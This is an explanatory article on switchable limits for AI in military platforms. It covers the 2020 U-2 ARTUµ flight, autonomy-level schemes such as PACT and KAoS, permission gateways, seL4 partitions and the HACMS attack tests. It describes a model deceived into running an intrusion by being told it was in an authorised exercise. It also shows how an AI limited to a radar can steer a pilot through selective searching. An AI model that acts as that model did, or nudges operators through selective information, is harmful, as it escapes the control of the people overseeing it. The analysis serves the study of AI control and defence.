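# Operator-Selectable Limits on AI in Military Platforms

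## The U-2 flight of 2020 and the basic terms

An operator-selectable limit is a setting that determines which parts of a military platform an AI may control. The people who use the platform can change it. A platform is whatever carries the AI, such as an aircraft, ship, vehicle or weapon. Its radar, jammer, flight controls and weapon release are subsystems, and a task that the AI performs with one of them, such as pointing the radar, is a function. An operator (the person who supervises the platform during a mission) can let the AI control only the radar, for example, and choose differently next time.

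The best-known public example is a US Air Force flight on 15 December 2020. A U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that dates from the 1950s, flew from Beale Air Force Base in California with a pilot at the controls and a program called ARTUµ operating its radar after take-off. According to the Air Force's announcement, *AI Copilot*, the flight was a reconnaissance mission during a simulated missile strike. ARTUµ searched for enemy launchers while the pilot, identified only by his call sign, Vudu, watched for threatening aircraft. Both tasks needed the same radar. The mission lasted two and a half hours, Breaking Defense reported.

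Kahn (2020), in *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*, traced ARTUµ to µZero, or MuZero, an algorithm from the London company DeepMind that can teach itself chess, Go and Atari video games without knowing the rules in advance. DeepMind told Kahn that it had no part in the project and had learned of it from the press. The U-2 Federal Laboratory, a small Air Force software team at Beale, turned a radar operator's work into a similar game, in which the program gained points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the enemy shot down the simulated U-2. The Air Force counted more than half a million simulated practice runs, while Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications* cited an Air Force official's figure of more than a million. Air Combat Command, the lab's parent organisation, counted 35 days from the order to the flight.

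Whoever set the reward for a launcher and the penalty for a lost aircraft largely decided, before the flight, how ARTUµ would divide the use of the radar. The Air Force published neither number.

### Roper's breaker box

The order had come from Will Roper, then the Air Force's assistant secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics. The idea of selectable limits comes from his account of the flight in *Popular Mechanics*, which The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020) reproduced at length. Roper compared the design to a house's breaker box. On the U-2, ARTUµ had "complete radar control" but no access to other subsystems. The breakers could have been set differently for another mission, such as a flight through a field of enemy radars. Roper wrote that the design "allows operators to choose what AI won't do" in order "to accept the operational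 risk of what it will."

Roper is proposing a trade-off in which an operator who has ruled out any interference with the flight controls can tolerate more uncertainty about how the AI handles the radar. Whether the trade-off is a good one depends on the risks on each side, and a single training flight provides little evidence about those. Roper also assumes that the switches work as intended, which depends on the software that enforces them. The Air Force named one software component, Kubernetes, an open-source tool for running and managing packaged programs, but did not explain what part, if any, it played in the blocking.

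It is also hard to tell exactly what was turned off. Aviation Week reported that ARTUµ had access to the radar but not to the aircraft's other sensors. The U-2 carries passive receivers that detect enemy transmissions, and crews often use them to decide where to point the radar. Without the receivers, the AI may have searched less well. According to Aviation Week, the Air Force accepted this because at that stage it cared more about winning the pilot's trust than about getting the most out of the software. This is the only specific drawback of the restriction that anyone reported for the flight, and Aviation Week raised it only as a possibility.

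The official announcement describes a wider job for ARTUµ, "sensor employment and tactical navigation". The two accounts agree if navigation meant suggesting where to go, but not if it meant steering the aircraft. The first meaning seems more likely, because the same announcement says that the pilot flew the aircraft. Defense News' *The tiny tech lab that put AI on a spyplane has another secret project* (2021) also reports that ARTUµ passed the locations of missile launchers to him. The Air Force does not appear to have explained the difference publicly.

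### Narrow scope, final say

ARTUµ controlled one sensor, for one purpose, in a scenario that the Air Force had built for the test, but its decisions within that scope were final. Roper wrote that there was "no pilot override" when ARTUµ chose between hunting for missiles and protecting the aircraft, and he called it the mission commander. ARTUµ could keep the radar searching for a launcher even if Vudu wanted to use it to check for a fighter.

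Vudu described the flight differently from Roper. "For the most part I was still very much the pilot in command," Vudu told the Washington Post, adding that the AI's role was "very narrow". Both accounts can be right, because Vudu was talking about control of the aircraft, while Roper was talking about the radar and which user got it when two wanted it at once.

The designers deliberately left out an override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment", according to Josh Benedetti, an Air Force spokesman. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield and a spokesman for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told Kahn that he found this disingenuous. Sharkey argued that the reconnaissance in the exercise helped to select targets for a missile strike, and that it is a small step from there to letting software direct the strike itself. The flight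 cannot settle whether such designs will lead there. Sharkey does, however, identify a weakness in the breaker-box picture. An AI that controls only a radar can still influence who gets shot at if the people who control the weapons act on what it finds.

How much the radar decision mattered is also uncertain. The War Zone noted that a U-2 does not normally carry an air-search radar. Aviation Week identified the radar as the aircraft's ASARS, which images the ground, and The War Zone said recent versions might also be able to search for aircraft. If the radar was poor at finding aircraft, Vudu lost little when ARTUµ kept it pointed at the ground.

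### What the Air Force did not publish

Neither the official announcements nor the press coverage around them describes the interface used to set the switches or lists the switches. It is also unclear who the "operators" in Roper's sentence were. They may have been the pilot, or the laboratory's engineers before take-off. *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready* (Hitchens, 2020) reports that three days after the flight, Roper told reporters he expected pilots to develop an instinct for when to hand an AI copilot more of "the reins" and when to pull them back. He was speaking of a future fighter, though, and by Roper's account Vudu could not change how the radar was shared from the cockpit.

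The Air Force also gave no quantitative results. It said that the pilot and the AI shared the sensor and achieved the mission objectives, but it did not report how many launchers ARTUµ found or missed, or how often ARTUµ kept the radar from the pilot.

Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, told Breaking Defense at the time that he could not make out the limits on the AI because there was "not enough in the announcement to really tell." The Air Force had also tested ARTUµ against a second "dynamic computer algorithm," which Gunzinger suspected was a benchmark, a proven program working on the same set of targets. DiMascio, in *U.S. Air Force Flies U-2 With A.I. Wingman*, took it to be the simulated enemy. The public record does not show which it was, and beating an enemy that fights back would mean something different from scoring well against a benchmark. Either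 way, as Aviation Week noted, no real adversary was trying to fool the AI.

The flight is good evidence that the Air Force put a learned program in charge of one subsystem of a crewed aircraft and reported no mishap. Roper's statement is the only evidence that operators can reconfigure such a system at will.

### AI, autonomy and authority

The Air Force presented the flight as the first time AI had served as a working member of a military aircrew, but software had already been taking control of aircraft for years. *Air Force U-2 Surveillance Plane Flies First Mission with AI Copilot* (Pawlyk, 2020) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had by then flown on its F-16 fighters for six years. This system had more power over the aircraft than ARTUµ did. If the pilot passes out and the aircraft heads for the ground, it takes the flight controls, levels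 the aircraft off and gives control back at a safe height.

AI and autonomy are therefore separate properties. AI is a way of building a function, in ARTUµ's case by training, while autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human intervention. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* gives the example of the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, rapid-fire guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Engineers developed them in the 1970s without any AI. Once a sailor has activated one, it searches for, tracks and shoots at whatever matches a preset profile. The US Department of Defense counts it as an autonomous weapon system because, once active, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Under the department's definition, such a system is autonomous even if the operator can override it. NATO defines autonomy more strictly on this point, as functioning "without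 outside intervention" within programmed parameters.

Another pair of terms, capability and authority, is more useful for reading Roper. Capability is what a system could do if nothing stopped it, and authority is what it may do at a given moment. The switches in a breaker box change only authority. The distinction helps in judging any list of blocked functions, because the AI may have been unable to use some of them anyway. The laboratory had trained ARTUµ to work a radar. Blocking such a program from the flight controls is a sensible precaution against faults, but it probably does not reduce performance, because the program has no skill at flying. The passive receivers are a better test of the bargain, since they might have helped.

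An AI can also have more authority over some parts of a platform than over others. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* criticises the four-decade-old habit of ranking machines on a single scale of automation, on which giving the machine more control always means giving the user less. The U-2 flight does not fit on such a scale, because ARTUµ had complete authority over one subsystem and, if Roper's account is exact, none over the rest.

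### Where the human stands

Writers on military AI usually describe a person's role in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop supervises and can intervene. A person out of the loop can neither approve actions nor intervene.

But people seldom say which loop they mean. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds a target on the aircraft's radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is inside a loop drawn around the decision to fire, but no human is inside one drawn around the last seconds of flight.

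The same exercise can be applied to the U-2 flight. Vudu was in the loop for flying the aircraft, which he did himself. He was out of the loop for dividing the radar's time, because he could not overrule the system, although the Air Force described him as coordinating with it on the sensor. There is therefore no single answer to whether the flight had a human in the loop. There rarely will be one for platforms with selectable limits, because every switch can put the human in a different place for a different function.

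Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that even a person in the loop may add only "a veneer of human oversight" if their job is to approve what a computer has already worked out.

### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen, a human-factors researcher, uses the term "bounded autonomy" for systems that act by themselves within limits set by people. He models the term on Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason sensibly but only about simplified versions of problems too large for them. Under a framework he borrows from Kaber, full autonomy would require viability (the system can keep functioning in its environment), independence (it needs no help from others) and self-governance (it sets its own goals). Bounded autonomy relaxes these requirements. The system performs a limited set of functions for a limited time, depends on parameters and mission constraints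 that people fixed beforehand, and pursues their goals using what it learned in controlled training.

ARTUµ fits this description closely, with its single sensor, two-and-a-half-hour flight and scoring rule. But Schraagen holds that all current weapon systems are boundedly autonomous, from guided missiles to loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target of a given class. The term is useful for correcting claims that such machines are under nobody's control, but it does not distinguish a well-chosen boundary from a careless one or specify whether anyone can move the boundary once the mission has begun.

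Schraagen also uses "mission autonomy" to mean people's decisions about what a system should do and under which constraints. Engineers tend to use the phrase to mean software that decides what the platform should do, as distinct from the software that keeps it flying or running. Below, "mission autonomy software" has the engineers' meaning.

### Three kinds of limit

Manheim and Homewood use a definition of control from management research, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". These verbs match different things an operator can do to an AI, and the word "limit" tends to obscure the differences.

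Blocking access, Roper's breaker switch, means that the AI cannot use a function at all. This limit is simple to state and, if the enforcement works, simple to reason about, but it does not restrict what the AI does with the functions it can still use.

Bounding leaves a function on but restricts how the AI may use it. The crew of a ship with a Phalanx or a Goalkeeper sets minimum and maximum values for features such as an incoming object's speed and angle of approach, and the gun fires only at objects within those limits. On the U-2, a bound might have reserved some minimum share of radar time for spotting hostile aircraft. Vudu would still have had no override, but ARTUµ could not have stopped looking for hostile aircraft for long. The Air Force did not say whether it had set any such bound.

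Stopping ends everything the AI is doing. For example, sailors can physically disable a close-in gun that no longer responds to commands. The great advantage of a stop over the other limits is that nobody has to predict what might go wrong. But it also ends whatever the system was doing well, and someone else has to take over the work. On the U-2, that would have been Vudu. Roper's "no pilot override" refers to the division of the radar, and the public accounts also omit whether Vudu could have shut ARTUµ down altogether.

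## What the operator can set

Since the 1970s, designers of supervised machines have considered settings between leaving a job to the operator and leaving it to the machine. The machine can list the options, recommend one, wait for approval, or go ahead unless somebody objects.

### From one scale to four stages

The best-known scale of such settings has ten steps and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how a distant operator and a computer could share the work of searching the seabed and recovering objects. At the first step, the computer gives no help. At the next three, it offers a full list of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At the fifth, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth, it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From the seventh to the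 ninth, it acts without asking, and the steps differ in how much it tells the person afterwards. At the tenth, it ignores the person altogether.

These steps mostly grade who decides. They barely cover who gathers the information, which was most of ARTUµ's job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The newer model keeps the old ten steps but applies them to only part of the task. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reproduces them under the 2000 paper's title for them, "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection".

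A radar that searches and sorts its own returns is highly automatic in the first two stages and not at all in the last two. An autopilot that holds whatever heading the pilot chooses is automatic only in the last stage. A single number for the level of automation would put both somewhere in the middle, although they can go wrong in quite different ways.

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model to designers deciding what to automate and how far. An operator who wants to change the level of automation during a mission needs a system with what researchers call adjustable autonomy, which means people can raise or lower its independence while it runs, either directly or through rules they have agreed to in advance. Two research projects from around 2000 show what settings such a system could have.

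### PACT: a contract for each task

British researchers came to the problem through pilots who black out or lose their sense of which way is up. Since the late 1980s, specialists in aviation medicine had discussed a "safety net" that would take over the aircraft until the pilot recovered. Taylor, Brown and Dickson recall in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* that pilots were wary of it and that the idea of overriding them was hard to sell. The Ministry of Defence's three-year Cognitive Cockpit project tried letting the pilot grant authority beforehand, task by task, under a scheme it called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks). PACT has six levels, most of them named after army terms for the support one unit gives another.

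| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Does the task |
| 1 | At Call | Gives advice if asked | Does the task, asking for advice if needed |
| 2 | Advisory | Gives advice unasked | Decides whether to follow it, and acts |
| 3 | In Support | Gives advice, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct Support | Announces an action and takes it | Can revoke the action |
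| 5 | Automatic | Acts | Can interrupt |

If the computer proposes jamming at level 3 and the pilot does not respond, the proposal lapses. At level 4, the jamming goes ahead unless the pilot objects. A busy pilot is less likely to respond, so the step from level 3 to level 4 may matter more in combat than any other on the scale. It also moves the pilot from being in the loop to being on the loop.

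The pilot agrees to a "contract" for each task, which sets a default level and the conditions under which it may change. In the project's display, for example, the release of chaff (reflective strips that confuse radar) had a default level of 5. If less than 30% of the chaff remained, the level could fall to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. Pilots could set levels as standing preferences or while planning the flight. They could also change them in the air with a touch screen, a voice command or the buttons on the throttle and stick, or let the software change them under rules they had accepted.

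The project demonstrated PACT to the ministry on 23 March 2001, using a mission in which a lone fighter meets two surface-to-air missile systems as it leaves a target it has just attacked. The response to the first system involved five settings at once. The computer needed authorisation to start jamming or release a decoy (both level 3), but it could stop jamming by itself (level 5). It only advised on the evasive turn (level 2). Chaff began at level 5 and dropped to 4 as the supply ran down. The jammer therefore had separate levels for turning on and off, which a single breaker labelled "jammer" could not have provided.

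Later in the storyboard, the aircraft is leaking fuel, and software that tracks the pilot's brain activity, heart rate and gaze classifies him as under strain. The levels for electronic countermeasures and flares rise from 3 to 4, while the level for missile-avoidance manoeuvres drops from 3 to 2 because hard manoeuvring burns fuel the aircraft can't spare. The levels can move in opposite directions because they are set separately, not by a single dial for the whole aircraft.

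Phil O'Dell, a Royal Air Force test pilot, flew the mission successfully more than once, presumably in a simulator, since the aircraft was a fictional fighter of 2015–2020. The designers had made the mission hard enough to defeat a pilot without such help, but Taylor and colleagues do not report any unaided runs for comparison, and O'Dell is the only pilot they name. It seems that a skilled pilot could work with a separate level for each task, but it is unclear whether the levels made him better at the mission. The episode in which the pilot becomes disoriented is even weaker evidence, since Taylor and colleagues added it to the storyboard afterwards as a walk-through on paper.

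### KAoS: permissions and obligations as policies

A PACT level fixes how much the computer may do with a task. It is less suited to rules such as "this program may send reports about submarines, but only to allies". In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues describe KAoS, a system for writing such rules. They built it with funding from NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to govern software agents, which are programs that work without constant supervision.

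KAoS has two main types of policy. Authorisations permit or forbid an action, and obligations require an action or waive the requirement. Either can apply to one agent, a class of agents, a group, or any agents running in a certain place. Administrators can change policies while the agents are running, and the agents do not have to consent to a policy or even have information about it.

An administrator can impose obligations, such as requiring an agent to report its status to a supervisor every five minutes. Software cannot force an agent to act the way it can block a forbidden action, so KAoS checks for missing reports. If one is missing, KAoS can reduce the agent's permissions, or query the agent and send the report on its behalf.

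An administrator also has to choose what happens when no policy applies. Bradshaw and colleagues call the two defaults "democracy", where an agent may do anything that no policy forbids, and "tyranny", where it may do only what a policy permits. If engineers added a new subsystem to an aircraft under the "democracy" default, the AI would have access to it until somebody added a policy forbidding it.

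Once people can write many policies, some will contradict each other. KAoS checks for three types of contradiction: an action that is both permitted and forbidden, one that is both required and not required, and one that is required but forbidden. It keeps the policy with the higher priority and narrows the other as little as possible.

The worked example comes from CoAX, an international experiment that modelled a military coalition of invented countries. One of them, Arabello, forbids all its agents to communicate with outsiders. It then gives one agent, Arabello-Intel, permission to send the coalition reports about enemy submarines, and gives this permission the higher priority. KAoS treats each policy as a box in a space whose dimensions are the agent, the type of action, the recipient and the content. Resolving the conflict means cutting the permission out of the prohibition. If the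 prohibition is A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ and the permission is B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ, what remains of the prohibition is made up of n pieces, of which the kth is

(A₁ ∩ B₁) × … × (Aₖ₋₁ ∩ Bₖ₋₁) × (Aₖ \ Bₖ) × Aₖ₊₁ × … × Aₙ

In words, the kth piece contains the cases that match the permission in the first k − 1 dimensions and fall outside it in the kth. For Arabello this leaves three prohibitions:

- Agents other than Arabello-Intel may not communicate with outsiders.
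- Arabello-Intel may not communicate with outsiders who do not belong to the coalition.
- Arabello-Intel may not send the coalition anything except the approved submarine reports.

The fourth piece is empty, because both policies concern the same type of action. An administrator then reviews the result before it takes effect.

Bradshaw and colleagues found that detecting and resolving policy conflicts consistently took a fraction of a second on a 1.2 GHz Pentium III. Loading each new policy into the reasoning software typically took about ten times as long. They did not yet understand why, but had recently written a workaround. Such delays might matter to a pilot, though hardly to a headquarters rewriting its rules for sharing information.

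The CoAX agents handled messages and sensor reports, and none of them flew an aircraft or fired a weapon. The team was beginning to apply the same approach to unmanned vehicles and to a softball-sized flying robot for spacecraft cabins. KAoS showed that software can represent detailed limits and detect contradictions between them, but it did not show that such limits suit a weapon platform.

### Permissions by type of employment

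*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent design, in which an agent's permissions vary with the kind of work it is doing. The agents would be built on large language models for Brazil's navy, army and air force. In administrative use, an agent may freely query logistics, financial and maintenance data, and it produces reports. In strategic use, it reads consolidated intelligence and writes analyses for general officers and the defence ministry. In operational use, it has command-and-control data for a whole theatre and proposes courses of action, which the operational commander must approve. In tactical use, it may receive live sensor data from a single platform, but it can only raise alerts and make suggestions. Humans keep direct control of anything that affects a weapon.

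The agent may not act on operational or weapon systems by itself under any of these headings. The headings differ most in the data it can read, so in the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues the settings mainly concern acquiring and analysing information. Restricting the data is a real limit, and PACT has no setting for it. Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype of their proposal, but they suggest measures for testing one, including how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to approve its recommendations.

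### A permission table for an invented aircraft

A permission table combines these ideas by listing the AI's functions and the authority it has over each at a given moment. Suppose an aircraft's AI can perform four functions: pointing the radar, operating the jammer, choosing the route and releasing weapons. Each function can be set to one of four levels: off, recommend, act after approval, or act. For a reconnaissance flight near enemy air defences, the table might look like this.

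| Function | Level | Area | Duration | Emission limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Act | Whole mission area | Whole flight | Reduced power |
| Jammer | Act after approval | Enemy territory only | 60 seconds per approval | Listed enemy frequencies only |
| Route | Recommend | – | – | – |
| Weapon release | Off | – | – | – |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for choosing the levels for AI that writes, defends and attacks software: how serious the consequences are, whether they can be reversed, how quickly somebody must act, how easily the result can be checked, and how exposed the system is to an adversary. These criteria apply fairly well to the aircraft. Releasing a bomb is irreversible, for example, whereas a badly aimed radar can be redirected a second later. For the jammer, the criteria conflict. A missile leaves little time for approval, which favours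 "act", but jamming also reveals the aircraft and may disrupt friendly radios, which favours asking first.

With on/off switches, the four functions allow 2⁴ = 16 configurations. With four levels each, they allow 4⁴ = 256. Adding parameters increases the total much faster. Suppose the operator can choose from three areas and three durations for any function on which the AI may act, with or without approval. Each function then has 20 possible settings: off, recommend, and nine versions of each of the other two levels. This gives 20⁴ = 160,000 configurations. A choice of three emission limits for both the radar and the jammer raises the total to about 1.25 million, and each added configuration may need testing.

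No pilot would choose from a list of that length. PACT lets pilots group tasks into "plays" and set the tasks in each play together, and a contract can rule out some levels before take-off. If the mission planners allow just two levels for each function and fix the parameters, the aircraft again has 16 configurations. These may differ from the 16 on the breaker box; for example, the two levels for the jammer could be "recommend" and "act after approval".

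### Why the switches are not independent

The arithmetic treats each row of the table as a separate choice, but the subsystems share an aircraft. The route determines what the radar can see. A jammer can interfere with the aircraft's own radar, and both give off signals that an enemy can detect. A sensible setting for one function may therefore be a poor choice given the settings of the others. Some of these conflicts are plain contradictions that software like KAoS could find, such as an obligation to jam any missile radar that locks on and a ban on emissions in the same area.

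It would not find a connection that runs through the pilot. If the operator lets the AI control the radar and turns off the other three functions, Sharkey's objection to the U-2 flight still applies to the weapons, because the pilot attacks targets that the radar has found. The AI's use of the radar also influences which enemy radars the pilot jams and which way the pilot flies.

An AI locked out of the flight controls can still strongly influence the pilot's route through its choice of where to search with the radar. Suppose two valleys lead home, each with one equally dangerous missile launcher, and the pilot takes whichever valley has fewer reported launchers. The AI spends most of its time searching the western valley, so it has a 90% chance of finding the launcher there and a 30% chance of finding the one in the east. If the two searches succeed or fail independently, the AI reports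 only the western launcher in 63% of cases (0.9 × 0.7) and only the eastern one in 3% (0.1 × 0.3). In the remaining 34%, it reports both or neither, which gives the pilot no reason to prefer either valley. The search pattern therefore leads the pilot to choose the eastern valley 21 times as often as the western one, even though every report is true.

The numbers are made up, and a cautious pilot would ask how thoroughly the radar had searched each valley. But the pilot has to think of asking, because a launcher that the radar missed does not appear on the screen. A recommended route does appear, so the pilot can consider and reject it.

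In the Cognitive Cockpit storyboard, the computer influences the pilot through open advice. Rerouting is at level 2, so the computer cannot change course. It offers two ways home and recommends the first. The pilot asks for details of both, accepts the recommendation, and eventually climbs to 20,000 feet on the heading the computer has given him. A script cannot show how often real pilots follow such advice, but this one shows how a system with no authority over the controls can determine the flight path. The Brazilian proposal would allow similar influence. Its agents may never fire a weapon, but they may help to rank targets, using criteria that commanders have set. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point in 2000, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

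An operator who wants to limit this influence could set the radar to "recommend", but then the pilot has to point it, which is the work that automation was meant to remove. The operator could instead control what the pilot sees. PACT specifies the information that comes with each level, and at level 5 the pilot receives an on/off indication, failure warnings, and performance data only if required. This is reasonable for chaff but seems backwards for a radar, because the pilot would learn least about the search when the AI had the most control over it. A KAoS-style obligation would suit the radar better. It would require the display to show, whenever the AI points the radar, which areas the radar has not searched and how long ago it last looked at the rest.

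## How software blocks access to a subsystem

An access gateway enforces the permission table, which has no effect on its own. The gateway is software or hardware between the AI and the subsystems, and it passes or blocks each command according to the table.

### Two commands from the AI

On the invented aircraft, suppose the pilot has left the radar at "act" and turned the jammer "off". The AI selects a valley to search. It has no direct connection to the radar, so it sends the gateway a message with fixed fields for the sender, the subsystem, the action and details such as bearing and power. A simple gateway would handle it like this:

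1. Check that the message is complete and that each value makes sense, such as a bearing between 0 and 360 degrees.
2. Confirm which program sent it, using a cryptographic signature or a channel that only the AI can write to.
3. Look up the radar in the permission table and compare the command with the area, duration and emission limit listed there.
4. Pass the command to the radar.
5. Record the command, the setting in force, the decision and the time.
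6. Tell the AI that the command went through.

A few seconds later, the AI detects a missile radar and sends a command to jam it. The message is complete and comes from the right program, but the table lists the jammer as off. The gateway sends nothing to the jammer, logs the refusal and replies that the operator has turned the function off. The AI can then drop jamming from its plan and recommend another route, which the table still allows. If it received only an error code, it could not tell a forbidden jammer from a broken one and might keep trying. Frequent refusals in the log suggest that something is wrong with either the AI's training or the setting.

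### Least privilege and the outside check

Such a table applies what security engineers call least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires. Nobody has to predict how a program will fail, because a program without access to the jammer cannot misuse it for any reason. But it is hard to know what access a task requires, as with the passive receivers that ARTUµ had to do without.

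If designers instead relied on the AI to leave the jammer alone, the limit would hold only as long as the AI interpreted its situation correctly. This applies whether they instruct a language model in plain English or deduct points for jamming from a program trained by reward, like ARTUµ. Burak Oktenli (2026), writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a cyberattack, disclosed by an AI developer in November 2025, in which a state-linked group convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations. Oktenli argues that safeguards inside a model share its blind spots, so a mechanism outside the model should make the binding decision. False data from an enemy may change what an aircraft's AI tries to do, but the permission table will still allow only the same actions.

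The gateway must not rely on the AI's explanation of a command either. If it allowed only "defensive" jamming and the AI classified each request, anyone who could deceive the AI about the situation could also get a command past the gateway. Checking the sender, subsystem and action does not require judging whether the jamming is defensive.

A gateway this simple, which examines commands one at a time, can miss harm that builds up over many of them. Oktenli describes this problem in systems that make hundreds of small decisions a minute, each of which looks acceptable. It also applies to the AI that steered the pilot into the eastern valley using only permitted radar commands. Oktenli proposes requiring a person's approval for the most serious actions and aborting them if approval doesn't arrive in time, but reports no test of the proposal. The intrusion is good evidence that internal safeguards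 can fail, though one case can't show how often they do.

### Containers, messages, kernels and relays

A container packages a program with the files it needs, and the computer's operating system keeps it apart from other programs. Containers are the method of separating programs most closely associated with the U-2 flight. The U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Federal Lab Achieves Flight with Kubernetes* (2020) reports that the laboratory first flew Kubernetes, a tool for managing containers, on 22 September 2020 and ran machine-learning programs on four onboard computers without harming the aircraft's flight or mission systems.

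On 16 October, two months before ARTUµ's flight, the laboratory changed software on a U-2 while it was flying. *U.S. Air Force Performs First Ever Code Change on a Flying U-2* (The Aviationist, 2020) reports that the first change started a container that wrote timestamped text to a log, and the second installed better target-recognition algorithms. The article cautions that the extent of the update was unclear and that deploying a new container is more like changing a configuration than changing code. The test showed that the laboratory could replace a program in flight, but nobody reported testing whether a container could access something it was not supposed to.

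Administrators can restrict which containers exchange messages, so containers could help enforce a permission table. However, all the containers on a computer normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to memory and devices. The Linux kernel has many millions of lines of code, and a single serious flaw in it can expose every container running on it.

Message permissions work at a finer scale, by requiring a certain level of authority for each type of command. NATO's STANAG 4586, a standard for controlling drones from different ground stations, uses them. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) explains that setting a drone's waypoints and controlling its camera require different levels. The drone must ignore commands from a ground station that lacks the necessary level. Before granting a level,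 the drone must take into account its current state and the permissions that people set at the start of the mission. Cofer and colleagues modelled these rules for an uncrewed helicopter and checked them with a tool that either proves that a design obeys its rules or produces a scenario in which it breaks them.

This is probably the closest system in service to the invented aircraft's permission table. The senders are ground stations, but designers could treat an onboard AI as one more sender. But message permissions don't protect a subsystem if the sender can reach it by a path that avoids the check.

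A separation kernel is designed to divide a computer into partitions that can communicate only over channels the designers have defined. The best-studied kernel that can do this is seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code and is more general than a traditional separation kernel. Under seL4, a program can use something only if it holds a "capability" for it, which is a reference combined with a set of rights. For example, a program without a capability for a platform's jammer cannot address it.

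Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe two guarantees that researchers have proved for suitably configured seL4 systems, with a computer checking each step. Let P be the policy that lists what each component may do to the others, and let A(s) be the authority that components actually hold when the system is in state s. The guarantee called authority confinement is that

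A(s) ⊆ P for every state s that the system can reach.

No component can gain more authority than the policy lists. Nor can any component change data unless the policy allows it, a guarantee called integrity. Suppose the policy gives the AI only one right over the rest of the system, to send messages to the gateway. The AI can then affect only itself and the part of the gateway that receives messages, whatever code it runs.

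Selectable limits complicate this because the operator can change the settings while P stays fixed. If the operator may turn the jammer on later, P has to let the gateway command the jammer from the start. The kernel can guarantee that the AI won't get around the gateway, but the gateway's code has to block jamming while the switch is off, and that code needs separate verification. Klein and colleagues warn of diminishing returns when an architecture changes while it runs or when security depends on large trusted components.

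A hardware interlock is a physical break in a circuit, such as a relay that the pilot opens with a switch. A software fault can't close the relay if no software can operate it. Oktenli recommends anchoring the authority check in hardware that the AI does not control. Of the four methods, this is the closest to a real breaker box. Cutting power to the jammer would take it away from the pilot too, so the relay has to be on the line that carries the AI's commands. The relay also can't distinguish enemy territory from friendly territory, but that hardly matters for weapon release, where the usual setting might be "off" for the whole flight.

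### HACMS: attacking a helicopter from inside

The best evidence that software partitions work on an aircraft comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS. The programme used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA attacked the original version and, according to Cofer and colleagues, broke in within an hour. Klein and colleagues write that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to hacking.

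Little Bird has a flight computer, which flies the aircraft, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided the software running on it into partitions. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management software in a language that rules out many common errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The engineers expected it to have security flaws and relied on the partition to contain them.

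The attackers then had six weeks to break in again, with access to the source code and all the design documents, but failed. Next, DARPA let them start from inside the camera's partition, with full administrator rights. They could do what they liked to the camera software, but they could not reach the other partitions or disrupt the flight.

The team repeated the attack in flight, with people aboard. In one test, they used an infected USB device to try to spread a virus from the data logger to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. In another, they used malicious code in the camera software to try to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. Both attacks failed, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

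Attackers in the camera's partition could still send false data to the mission manager, which therefore had to check it. Similarly, a partition can restrict an AI to a radar but can't ensure that the AI's reports are complete or accurate.

HACMS was a hard test of isolation, since full control of a partition is about the worst case for a faulty AI. It was a much weaker test of selectable limits, because the camera never needed to control the flight and the engineers could give it a fixed boundary. A mission AI needs several subsystems and may need different ones an hour later.

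The proofs also did not cover the whole helicopter. Its flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such proofs, which Cofer and colleagues considered acceptable because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the proofs and the security of the whole system remained informal. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) makes the much broader claim that its tools can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" in nearly all military systems, but concedes that the methods require rare expertise and that the tools initially take more time and effort than ordinary ones.

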